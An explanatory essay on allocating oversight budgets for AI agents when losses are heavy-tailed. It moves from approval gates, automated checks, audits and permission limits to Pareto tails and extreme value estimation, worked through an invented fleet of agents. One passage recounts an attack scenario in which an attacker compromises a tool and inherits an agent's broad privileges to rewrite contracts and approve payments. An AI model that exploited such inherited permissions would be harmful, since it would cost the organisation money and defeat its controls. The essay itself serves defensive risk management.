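# Sizing oversight of AI agents when harms from actions are heavy-tailed

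## Oversight budgets and heavy-tailed losses

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over several steps and operates other software to do so. It may answer a customer, correct a database record or pay an invoice. An organisation's oversight budget is the money, reviewers' time and computing it spends on checking what its agents do. This budget is rarely enough to check everything. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) concedes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

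An AI agent's mistakes range from a misfiled note to a deleted production database, and a handful of the largest could do more damage than all the rest together. Statisticians call such loss distributions heavy-tailed. An organisation facing them can't decide what to check just by looking at where mistakes are most common, as it could if every mistake did about the same damage. How heavy the tail is affects both how much checking is worth paying for and which actions should get it.

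### Actions and what they put at risk

An action is one step by which an agent changes something outside itself, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Some actions are much easier to reverse than others. The scale in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes, starting with reading, which has no side effects. Internal case notes count as reversible, merged code as semi-reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a released wire transfer as irreversible.

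An agent's permission to use a tool doesn't show whether anyone can repair a mistake made with it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition once the customer opens it. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes and put 333 in the safest, which covers tools that only read. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. The labels are tentative drafts, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched when Sufi rechecked a sample with AI help, and most of the rest came out higher.

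A reversible mistake may also do great harm before someone corrects it. An action is therefore consequential if its worst outcome is very harmful or irreversible, and routine otherwise.

An action's exposure is the most it could lose given the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from four other countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Its example is a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights, and can then rewrite contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The exposure in this example comes from the agent's permissions rather than from the tool itself.

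### Four forms of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that effective oversight should make harm less likely, less severe, or both. Four forms of oversight matter most for a budget.

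When an action needs prior approval, the agent stops and waits for a person to agree. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. Approval can stop a harmful action before it does any damage, but every request takes somebody's time and delays the work. People who face many requests also stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue".

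In an automated check, software reviews each action first. The software, either a fixed rule or another AI model, allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Each check costs little to run, but false alarms are a problem because nearly all actions are harmless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that wrongly flagging 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million such actions, which can easily outnumber the correct flags when real errors are rare.

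In an after-the-fact audit, a reviewer goes through the log of what the agent has done. The audit comes too late to prevent any loss those actions caused, but it may catch a reversible error in time to undo it, and it can reveal a recurring fault before the fault does more damage.

Permission limits are technical caps on what an agent can spend, delete or reach. They work without anyone watching the agent as it acts. A $5,000 payment cap holds even if nobody notices that a payment is wrong, and it mainly limits the size of the loss. Permission limits also prevent the agent from doing some legitimate work.

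Organisations mix these forms. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them afterwards. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar division and adds a limit on each reviewer's workload. Once the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers.

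A ceiling on referrals makes sense because a reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical automated guards on the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The second guard can produce the worse outcome, even though it looks safer, because its routine referrals use up the attention that the one dangerous action needed. On this view, overseeing agents is partly a problem of allocating limited attention. A check's detection rate is the share of harmful actions it stops.

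### Frequency, severity and averages

Frequency (how often errors happen) and severity (the size of the loss when one happens) describe the losses from any group of actions. The expected loss is the expected number of errors multiplied by the average severity.

The "average" loss can refer to the mean or the median, and the two can differ widely when losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, nine costing $20 and one costing $10,000. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of errors, is $1,018. The median, which is the middle value when the losses are sorted by size, is $20. Someone who had seen only typical errors would guess the median and underestimate the total loss by a factor of about fifty. Quantiles extend the idea of the median. The 99% quantile, for example, is the amount that 99 losses in 100 do not exceed.

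### Thin, lognormal and Pareto tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest values. Human height has a thin tail. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times the height of the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), no single observation changes the overall picture much in a big enough thin-tailed sample, but rare events have a disproportionate effect on it when tails are thick.

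When two losses add up to an unusually large total, both were probably fairly large if the tail is thin, but if the tail is heavy, one was probably enormous and the other ordinary. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) discusses this heavy-tailed pattern as the "principle of a single big jump". For an organisation with heavy-tailed losses, a terrible year is therefore usually the result of one terrible event.

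Two heavy-tailed families come up repeatedly in work on losses. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Its large values can be very large, but its mean is always finite. The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail still, and a simple formula:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x at or above m

The left side is the probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x, and m is the smallest possible loss. The tail index, α, controls how quickly that probability falls as x grows, and a lower α means a heavier tail. At α = 2, losses above $200,000 are a quarter as common as losses above $100,000. At α = 1.1, they are almost half as common, and the same ratio applies to losses above $200 million and $100 million.

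The median of a Pareto distribution is m × 2^(1/α), and its mean is m × α/(α − 1). As α falls towards 1 the mean grows without limit, and at 1 or below it is infinite. Any actual set of losses still has an average, of course. Newman explains that this average then jumps about from one sample to the next and is no guide to what the next sample will bring. (Newman's exponent is one higher than the tail index, so the same boundary appears there as 2.)

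The following figures, calculated for three distributions with the same mean of $110,000, show how little one can learn from the mean alone. The exponential distribution is the thin-tailed example.

| | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $76,000 | $18,800 | $18,800 |
| 1 loss in 100 exceeds | $507,000 | $1.5 million | $658,000 |
| 1 loss in 10,000 exceeds | $1.0 million | $20 million | $43 million |
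| 1 loss in 1,000,000 exceeds | $1.5 million | $143 million | $2.8 billion |
| Share of the total from the largest 1% | 6% | 33% | 66% |

The loss size that one loss in a hundred exceeds is larger under the lognormal than under the Pareto. The Pareto gives larger losses only at rarer levels, where an organisation with a few hundred recorded losses has hardly any data.

For the Pareto distribution, a short formula gives the bottom row of the table. Let p be the fraction of losses that counts as "the largest", say 1%. Setting P(X > x) equal to p and solving for x shows that these losses start at m × p^(−1/α). Losses above any threshold again follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, and the threshold takes the place of m. Their mean is therefore p^(−1/α) times the mean of all losses. They make up a fraction p of the losses by number, so their share of the total is

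p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α)

which holds whenever α is above 1. At α = 2 the largest 1% of losses account for 10% of the total. At α = 1.2 they account for about 46%. A fairly small change in α can thus move the bulk of the money into a few events, which is awkward, because α is hard to estimate from the small samples that most organisations have.

### An example fleet

The calculations below all use the same invented example, a fleet of AI agents that takes 1,000,000 actions a month.

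| | Routine actions | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected errors a month | 9,990 | 1 |
| Cost of an error | $20 | Pareto, with m = $10,000 and α = 1.1 |

The consequential errors have a median cost of about $18,800 and a mean of $110,000, as in the Pareto column above. About 93% of them cost less than the mean. If errors occur independently, more than a third of months will pass without one. After a year, the operator might have a dozen on record, the largest probably around $100,000 and none close to the multi-million-dollar loss that the same distribution allows.

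The example assumes that each review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, whatever the action. The catch rate is optimistic, because real reviewers tire and find some errors much harder to spot than others. The example also sets no limit on a single loss. In practice, the agent's permissions would limit it or, failing that, the organisation's funds would.

Reviewing all million actions would cost $2 million a month, ten times the total cost of the routine errors (about $200,000 a month), and would still miss a fifth of those errors. Using an automated filter to select actions for review would cost less, but a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would still send reviewers nearly 10,000 harmless actions a month, at a cost of almost $20,000.

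## Why average costs send review to the wrong actions

Reviewing every action would cost the example fleet's operator far more than it saves, so the operator has to choose which actions to review by comparing the cost of each review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Assigning every error the same average cost simplifies the comparison, but in this fleet it ranks the actions for review in the wrong order.

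### When a review is worth its cost

If an action goes ahead unreviewed, its expected loss is the probability of an error times the expected severity. A review removes part of that loss, and the detection rate determines how much. An action is therefore worth reviewing when

error probability × detection rate × expected severity > cost of the review

The same rule appears in other fields in slightly different forms. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a person should check an entry that software has read from a financial document when q < 1 − r − c/L. Here q is the probability that the software read the entry correctly, r is the probability that the entry is still wrong after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If the reviewer catches a fraction d of errors, r equals (1 − q)(1 − d), and the condition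 becomes (1 − q) × d × L > c, which is the rule above.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate threshold for each bank transfer. The bank should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of investigating divided by the amount transferred. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The expected loss from letting it through is €100, while an investigation costs perhaps €10, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate.

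For the example fleet, the value of one review is:

- Routine action: 1% × 80% × $20 = $0.16
- Consequential action: 0.1% × 80% × $110,000 = $88

Reviewing a consequential action prevents 550 times as much expected loss as reviewing a routine one, even though the consequential action is a tenth as likely to go wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 consequential actions costs $2,000 a month and prevents an expected $88,000 in losses, while spending the same amount on routine actions prevents an expected $160.

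A $2 review is worth its cost only if an error is likely enough. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets the threshold probability at the review's cost divided by the loss it prevents. In the fleet, this threshold is 12.5% for a routine action and about 1 in 44,000 for a consequential one.

These inputs are more complicated in practice. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay to other queued work in the cost of a review, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. The detection rate also drops as reviewers tire, a central concern of *Oversight Has a Capacity*. But reviewing the fleet's consequential actions would be worthwhile even if these numbers were well off. At $2 a review, a reviewer who caught only one consequential error in fifty would still be worth paying. Severity is the input most likely to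 cause problems.

### One cost for every error

Suppose the operator keeps a single log of errors and doesn't sort them by type. A typical month might contain 9,990 routine errors at $20 each and one consequential error at its median cost of $18,800. The total is about $218,600, or roughly $22 per error. Using that figure for both types of action gives:

- Routine action: 1% × 80% × $22 = $0.18
- Consequential action: 0.1% × 80% × $22 = $0.018

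When both actions are assigned the same cost, reviewing the routine one looks ten times as valuable as reviewing the consequential one, because its error rate is ten times as high. Any other shared cost would produce the same ranking, since it cancels out of the comparison.

Neither review appears to be worth $2, so an operator who strictly followed this arithmetic would review nothing and lose a net saving of $86,000 a month. An operator who already employed reviewers would assign them to routine actions.

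Using a single cost per error is easier to defend in a factory, where one faulty part usually does about as much damage as another of the same design. W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, derived a rule that compares the share of defective parts with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. As Papadakis explained in 1985, the rule always recommends inspecting either every part or none. It assumes a stable production process under continuous monitoring, and Papadakis describes several manufacturing cases in which practice agreed with the rule. The damage from an AI agent's actions can vary far more, even when the actions all go through the same tool and appear in the same log.

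### Counting errors instead of losses

An operator who judges reviewers by the number of errors they catch can make the same mistake without estimating any costs, because the count treats all errors as equally costly. A thousand reviews of routine actions catch about eight errors, while a thousand reviews of consequential actions catch fewer than one on average, so these reviewers have a good reason to stay with the routine work.

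Höppner and colleagues found that the choice of measure can change which fraud model looks best. They compared four models on 31,763 transactions from a large bank, of which 506 were fraudulent. They trained two of the models to minimise the money lost and the other two on standard statistical targets. One of the money-minimising models saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that were correct. The two goals didn't conflict on a second, public set of card transactions, where the money-minimising models also had the better F1 scores.

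Success rates for AI agents have a similar weakness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. The paper's own safety score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, counting low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

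A high-severity violation thus counts four times as much as a low-severity one, but in the example fleet the average consequential error costs 5,500 times as much as a routine error. If the operator used these weights to allocate review, treating routine errors as low-severity and consequential errors as high-severity, reviewing a routine action would still seem 2.5 times as valuable as reviewing a consequential one. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to compare agents, not to assign reviewers. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure.

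Error counts can also fall while losses rise. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They argue that the largest losses from single incidents appear to have grown over a similar period. Their data are noisy, as they acknowledge, and cover only a few years. After an 80% fall in frequency, the expected loss per unit of use would still be higher than before if average severity had risen more than fivefold.

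### What a loss log leaves out

Keeping a separate log for consequential actions solves the pooling problem. The average loss in that log is a much better estimate of expected severity than the pooled average, but it will usually still be too low, because much of the true mean comes from rare, large losses that the log is unlikely to contain.

The Pareto formula shows how much. The largest fraction p of losses accounts for p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. At α = 1.1 the exponent is 1/11, so the losses that make up half the total satisfy

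p^(1/11) = 1/2, which gives p = 1/2^11 = 1/2,048

Half of the $110,000 mean comes from losses above about $10.2 million (m × p^(−1/α) = $10,000 × 2^10). Losses this large occur once in 2,048 consequential errors, or about once in 170 years at 12 errors a year.

Even a ten-year log has only about a 6% chance of containing such a loss. Without one, the average logged loss is about $55,000 over the long run, and it is often lower in short logs.

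Occasionally the log's average is too high instead. If a loss above $10.2 million happened in the first year, the average would jump to at least $850,000, nearly eight times the true mean, and an operator who relied on it would spend too much on review. If the same loss came a decade later, the operator would probably have spent too little until then.

More data stabilizes the average very slowly. Taleb (2018) calculates in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, it takes 543 observations to get an average as stable as 30 observations give under a bell curve. At an index of about 1.14, where the tail is still slightly thinner than the example fleet's, it takes over a billion more observations than under a bell curve, and the fleet records 12 a year.

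Real records can mislead in the same way. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates that the true average number of deaths in a conflict is almost three times the recorded average when smaller conflicts are included. That estimate depends on a fitted tail and an assumed upper limit on deaths. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* calls the true average the "shadow" mean and recommends calculating it from the distribution instead of averaging the sample.

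Logs of AI errors also go out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks coding agents can finish on their own is doubling roughly every four months. An operator that waited years to record enough losses would have data on agents it no longer used and tasks it no longer assigned.

The following table gives the apparent value of one review under four estimates of severity, to separate the effect of pooling from the effect of relying on typical logged losses.

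| Severity estimate | Routine review | Consequential review |
|---|---|---|
| True means, types kept separate ($20 and $110,000) | $0.16 | $88 |
| Typical losses, types kept separate ($20 and $18,800) | $0.16 | $15 |
| True means, types pooled ($31) | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| Typical losses, types pooled ($22) | $0.18 | $0.018 |

Pooling reverses the ranking even when the operator knows the true means. Using typical losses leaves the ranking intact but cuts the apparent value of reviewing a consequential action from $88 to $15. The operator would still choose the review if it cost $2, but would wrongly skip it if it needed a specialist and cost $30.

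The reversal also occurs with a less heavy tail. At α = 2, with the same smallest loss of $10,000, the mean consequential loss is only $20,000. A consequential review is then worth $16, a hundred times as much as a routine one, but pooling would still put the routine review first.

### One severity in an automation-risk formula

More elaborate formulas can hide the same problem. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

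P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of a harm. The formula separates the quality of an AI system from the quality of the controls around it. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on the system and too little on the controls.

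Their worked example is a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000 on average. With little human oversight, 85% of failures lead to harm, so the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. Human review of approvals above $10,000 cuts that share to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, so the net benefit is $950,000 a month.

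This is a good case for having some review, but the lender can't tell from the $50,000 average which reviews bring most of the benefit. Suppose 99% of the applications would each cost $10,000 if they went wrong and the other 1% would each cost $4.01 million. The average is still $50,000, and every result in the example stays the same. If the lender could recognise the expensive 1% in advance, and failures were equally likely in both groups, reviewing just ten applications a month would provide about 80% of the savings from reviewing all 1,000.

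The example also keeps the average severity at $50,000 after review begins. If reviewers look only at the larger approvals, the remaining harms should be smaller on average. Srivastava and Sah list the relationship between severity and automation as an open question.

Severity multiplies both sides of the equation for dividing a fixed budget between preventing failures and stopping failures from causing harm, so it cancels. The best division is the same whether the average harm costs $50 or $50 million. This is correct for a single stream of similar decisions, but it doesn't help an operator decide which actions to review, because those actions differ mainly in severity.

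Srivastava and Sah's other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They use an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million in place of an average severity, set the $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, and conclude that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. But this puts the loss from a single deployment into a formula for the average loss over many. A deployment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing could also have led to a loss of that size.

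An older objection applies to any formula of this kind. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a frequent nuisance. They define risk as the whole curve that shows how likely losses of each size are, since a single number is "not a big enough concept". (Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick for their safety score, although the score is a product of exactly this type.)

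A single number is still useful for deciding whether a review is worthwhile, if it refers to the right actions. Srivastava and Sah's formula leads to the review rule above when applied to one type of action at a time, because review works by lowering the probability that a failure causes harm.

### What expected value gets right

Expected value, calculated separately for each action, already favours reviewing the consequential ones. In the example fleet, it favours them by 550 to 1 without any added risk aversion. However, this calculation requires a finite mean.

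Recent guidance on AI oversight also ranks actions by their consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, keeps severe or irreversible cases in one of its top two tiers even when their controls have passed verification. An organisation following either would be unlikely to assign all its reviewers to $20 errors.

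Some designs also limit the probability of a large loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes an automated gate for agents that rely on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of a loss above a set amount are both low enough. The limit on probability can stop some actions that look acceptable on average, but it does not measure how far a loss might exceed the set amount.

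Small errors can also add up to a lot of money. The fleet's routine errors cost about $200,000 a month, nearly twice the $110,000 expected from consequential errors. In the bank data from Höppner and colleagues, one of the cost-minimising models saved €0.62 per transaction compared with its standard counterpart. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 transactions a day would save €62,000 a day.

The operator should therefore care about routine errors, but paying $2 to prevent $0.16 of loss is a poor way to reduce them. An automated check with the same detection rate would pay if it cost less than $0.16 per action, including the time people spend on its false alarms. Fixing a fault that causes many of the errors might be cheaper still. (Whether this would also prevent some of the large errors is a separate question, and the cost figures can't settle it.)

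Some routine actions are also worth having a person review. If a missing invoice number or a conflicting record raised the chance of an error to 20%, a review would be worth $3.20, well above its cost.

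## Estimating losses larger than any yet recorded

Insurers have long had to price losses larger than any on record. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, considers an insurer asked to cover the part of a fire loss between 50 million and 200 million Danish kroner. The Danish record for 1980 to 1990 contained 2,156 fire losses over one million kroner, but only six in that range. A curve fitted to the whole record would mostly follow the smaller losses and might fit the large ones badly. Estimating probabilities from the frequency of past losses would be worse, because it would give any loss larger than the largest on record a probability of zero.

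Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate events more extreme than any yet recorded. Its central result is that the tails of very different distributions take the same few shapes far enough out. An analyst can therefore fit one of these shapes to the fairly large losses on record and extend the curve to larger ones. Hydrologists used the theory for floods before insurers adopted it. Banks now use it too, as do researchers who forecast rare language-model failures.

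### Block maxima

The older method divides the record into equal periods, usually years, and keeps only the largest loss from each. The largest of n losses tends to grow with n, so the theory first rescales it, subtracting one number and dividing by another, both of which depend on n. The Fisher–Tippett theorem of 1928 states that if the rescaled maximum of n independent losses settles down to any distribution as n grows, that distribution has the form

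H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

apart from a shift and a change of scale. McNeil compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which does the same job for sums. The shape parameter ξ separates three types of limit:

- **Fréchet (ξ above 0).** The tail falls off like a power of the loss. The Pareto distribution belongs here, with ξ = 1/α.
- **Gumbel (ξ equal to 0).** The formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). The normal, exponential and lognormal distributions belong here.
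- **Weibull (ξ below 0).** Losses have a fixed upper limit, as in the uniform distribution.

McNeil calls the lognormal medium-tailed because it belongs to the Gumbel group, but its tail approaches the group's limit of ξ = 0 very slowly. The lognormal shown earlier beside the example fleet's Pareto distribution, with a mean of $110,000, has a tail that curves as if ξ were about 0.58 near the loss that one error in 100 exceeds. Near the loss that one error in 10,000 exceeds, the figure is still about 0.41. An operator who fitted the tail near the one-in-100 loss and extended it would overestimate the rarest losses.

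Block maxima also waste data. Five years of the fleet's records contain about 60 consequential errors, and yearly maxima would use only five of them. They would leave out the second-largest error of a bad year even if it caused a larger loss than any error in the other four years. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) reports wide agreement among statisticians that keeping all losses above a threshold uses data more efficiently.

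### Peaks over a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every loss above a threshold u and models the excess y, the amount by which the loss exceeds u. De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, introduces the idea with a light bulb that has burned for t hours. If bulb lifetimes are exponential, the remaining life has the same distribution however long the bulb has lasted. De Haan proved that if lifetimes have no upper bound and the distribution of the rescaled remaining life converges as t grows, the limiting distribution is either exponential or Pareto.

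De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, gave their names to the general result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. It states that as u rises towards the largest possible loss, the distribution of the excess approaches the generalized Pareto law:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that a loss exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u. The scale parameter β depends on the threshold, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the formula for maxima. When ξ = 0, the right side becomes e^(−y/β). The theorem applies whenever the rescaled maximum has one of the three limits above. Pickands says this condition holds for all common continuous distributions.

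The value of ξ also determines which averages exist. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, who wrote a standard textbook on risk management, state in their slides *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (2005) that for positive ξ the average of X^k does not exist when k is 1/ξ or more. The mean (k = 1) therefore does not exist when ξ is 1 or more, which is the same boundary as α = 1. The variance is infinite when ξ is one half or more.

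The example fleet's losses follow the law exactly at every threshold because they are Pareto-distributed. Their ξ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so their variance is infinite. At a threshold of u, their β is u/1.1, which is about $9,100 when u is $10,000 and $91,000 when u is $100,000. Real losses follow the law only approximately, and only above a high enough threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. A threshold that is too low biases the fit by including ordinary losses that don't follow the law, and one that is too high leaves too few losses for a reliable fit. To choose a threshold, analysts usually start with two plots.

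The mean-excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which the losses above v exceed it. If the generalized Pareto law holds above u and ξ is below 1, this average is

e(v) = (β + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

which is a straight line in v. The analyst looks for the point beyond which the plot runs straight. The line is flat for exponential losses and rises for heavy-tailed ones. In the example fleet e(v) equals 10v, so errors that cost more than $10,000 exceed that figure by $100,000 on average, and errors that cost more than $100,000 exceed that by $1 million.

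*A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) describes the plot as a widely used tool for checking the generalized Pareto model. The plot is hard to read when the tail is as heavy as the fleet's, because each point towards the right averages only a handful of losses, and one huge loss can raise all of those points. When ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, so there is no line for the plot to estimate.

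A stability plot avoids averaging the raw losses. The analyst refits the model at a series of thresholds u and plots the estimates of ξ and β − ξu, which should both level off once the threshold is high enough for the model to hold. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so a flat stretch is weaker evidence than it looks.

Even experts with plenty of data disagree about thresholds. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 selection procedures and apply most of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua to estimate the 100-year rainfall, the daily total exceeded about once a century. Fourteen procedures based on the generalized Pareto law gave estimates between 108 and 125 millimetres. Another 21, most based on the Hill estimator described below, gave estimates between 48 and 348 millimetres. Belzile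 and Davison conclude that there is no "correct threshold", because real distributions shift gradually from their ordinary behaviour to their tail behaviour.

They also suggest keeping at least 20 or so losses above the threshold. An operator with 60 errors therefore has little choice of threshold, and would do better to report the estimate at several thresholds than to search for the right one.

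### Fitting the tail and reading off a rare loss

Suppose k of the n recorded losses exceed u, by amounts y₁ to y_k. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of ξ and β that make these excesses most probable. In practice, a computer searches for the pair that maximises

−k ln β − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/β)

The probability that a new loss exceeds some large amount x is then the share of losses above u, k/n, times the generalized Pareto probability of an excess of x − u. Setting this product to 1/T and solving for x gives the loss exceeded once in T errors:

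x = u + (β/ξ) × ((Tk/n)^ξ − 1)

For large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 60 losses (k = 60) and an estimated ξ of 0.91, the standard error is 0.25 and the 95% range is 0.43 to 1.39. That range includes both tails with a finite variance and tails with an infinite mean.

Belzile and Davison found in simulations that maximum likelihood performs worse once ξ reaches 0.5, though they add that such tails are rare in applications. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) give an example in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, where estimates of ξ for marine liability claims run between 0.8 and 1.1, so the distribution may not have a finite mean.

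An analyst who is willing to assume a Pareto-like tail can get a tighter estimate from the method that Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, introduced. The Hill estimator of the tail index is

α = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

where x₁ to x_k are the losses above u. In words, it divides each large loss by the threshold, takes logarithms, averages them and inverts the result. Its standard error is about α/√k. The loss exceeded once in T errors becomes u × (Tk/n)^(1/α).

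α is much easier to estimate than the mean because its estimate uses the logarithms of the losses. If the largest of the fleet's 60 losses had been $5.8 million instead of $580,000, the average loss would have risen by $87,000, but the estimate of α would have fallen only from 1.10 to 1.06.

Ahmad and Dobson's *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (2026) found the same advantage with power cuts. They built an index from the logarithms of the number of line outages in each large event, and calculated that it needs about 199 events for a standard error of 10%, compared with about 1,090 for the same index without logarithms. The utility they studied recorded 558 large events in six years, but the example fleet would take more than 16 years to record 199 consequential errors.

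The Hill estimator still depends on the threshold. Analysts plot it against k, the number of largest losses used, and look for a level stretch. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) shows that this works well for Pareto data and for the Danish fires. But for one simulated sample of 5,000 observations, they write that a reader "would have to be paranormal" to find the true value with confidence. Putting k on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the part of the plot that uses only the largest losses, made the value much clearer. They recommend drawing both versions, because nobody knows in advance which type of tail the data have.

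### Sixty errors in the example fleet

After five years, the fleet's operator has recorded about 60 consequential errors, all with losses above $10,000. Suppose that, with $10,000 as the threshold, the logarithms of each loss divided by the threshold add up to 54.5. The Hill estimate is then 60/54.5, or 1.1, which matches the true value. Its standard error is 1.1/√60, or 0.14, so the 95% range is roughly 0.82 to 1.38. Because that range includes 1, five years of records aren't enough to tell whether the average loss is finite.

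The operator wants to know the loss that one error in 12,000 would exceed. At 12 errors a year, the chance of exceeding that loss in any given year is about one in a thousand. Because every recorded loss is above the threshold, the formula reduces to $10,000 × 12,000^(1/α).

| Tail index α | Exceeded once in 60 errors | Once in 1,200 errors | Once in 12,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | $1.5 million | $57 million | $940 million |
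| 0.9 | $950,000 | $26 million | $341 million |
| 1.1 | $410,000 | $6.3 million | $51 million |
| 1.3 | $230,000 | $2.3 million | $14 million |
| 1.38 | $190,000 | $1.7 million | $9 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 8 at the edge of the data and about 100 at the level the operator cares about. The central estimate of $51 million is nearly 90 times the largest loss in a typical record of 60 errors.

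This calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the Pareto law holds for all losses above $10,000. If the operator assumed it only for the 20 largest losses, the same estimate of 1.1 would have a 95% range from 0.62 to 1.58. The loss exceeded once in 12,000 errors could then be from about $5 million to $18 billion.

Ahmad and Dobson faced a similar objection to extending a fitted line past the largest blackout on record. They accept that the uncertainty is considerable, but argue that accounting for the largest events approximately is better than ignoring them, because those events dominate the risk. The same argument applies to the fleet. An operator who refused to extrapolate would in effect be planning for a worst loss of around half a million dollars, and the one-in-a-thousand-year figure is far above that in every row of the table.

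The formula also gives the effect of review on rare losses. If reviewers stop 80% of consequential errors regardless of size, 2,400 get through in 1,000 years instead of 12,000. The loss exceeded once in that time falls from $51 million to $12 million at α = 1.1, and from $341 million to $57 million at α = 0.9. The reviews cost $24,000 a year at either value of α.

Albrecher and Beirlant point out that contract limits or the value of the insured buildings often cap claims, so an unlimited Pareto tail gives some probability to impossible losses. Annual flood losses in Germany between 1980 and 2013 follow a Pareto distribution except in about the 15 years with the largest losses. The fitted ceiling on these losses is 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings.

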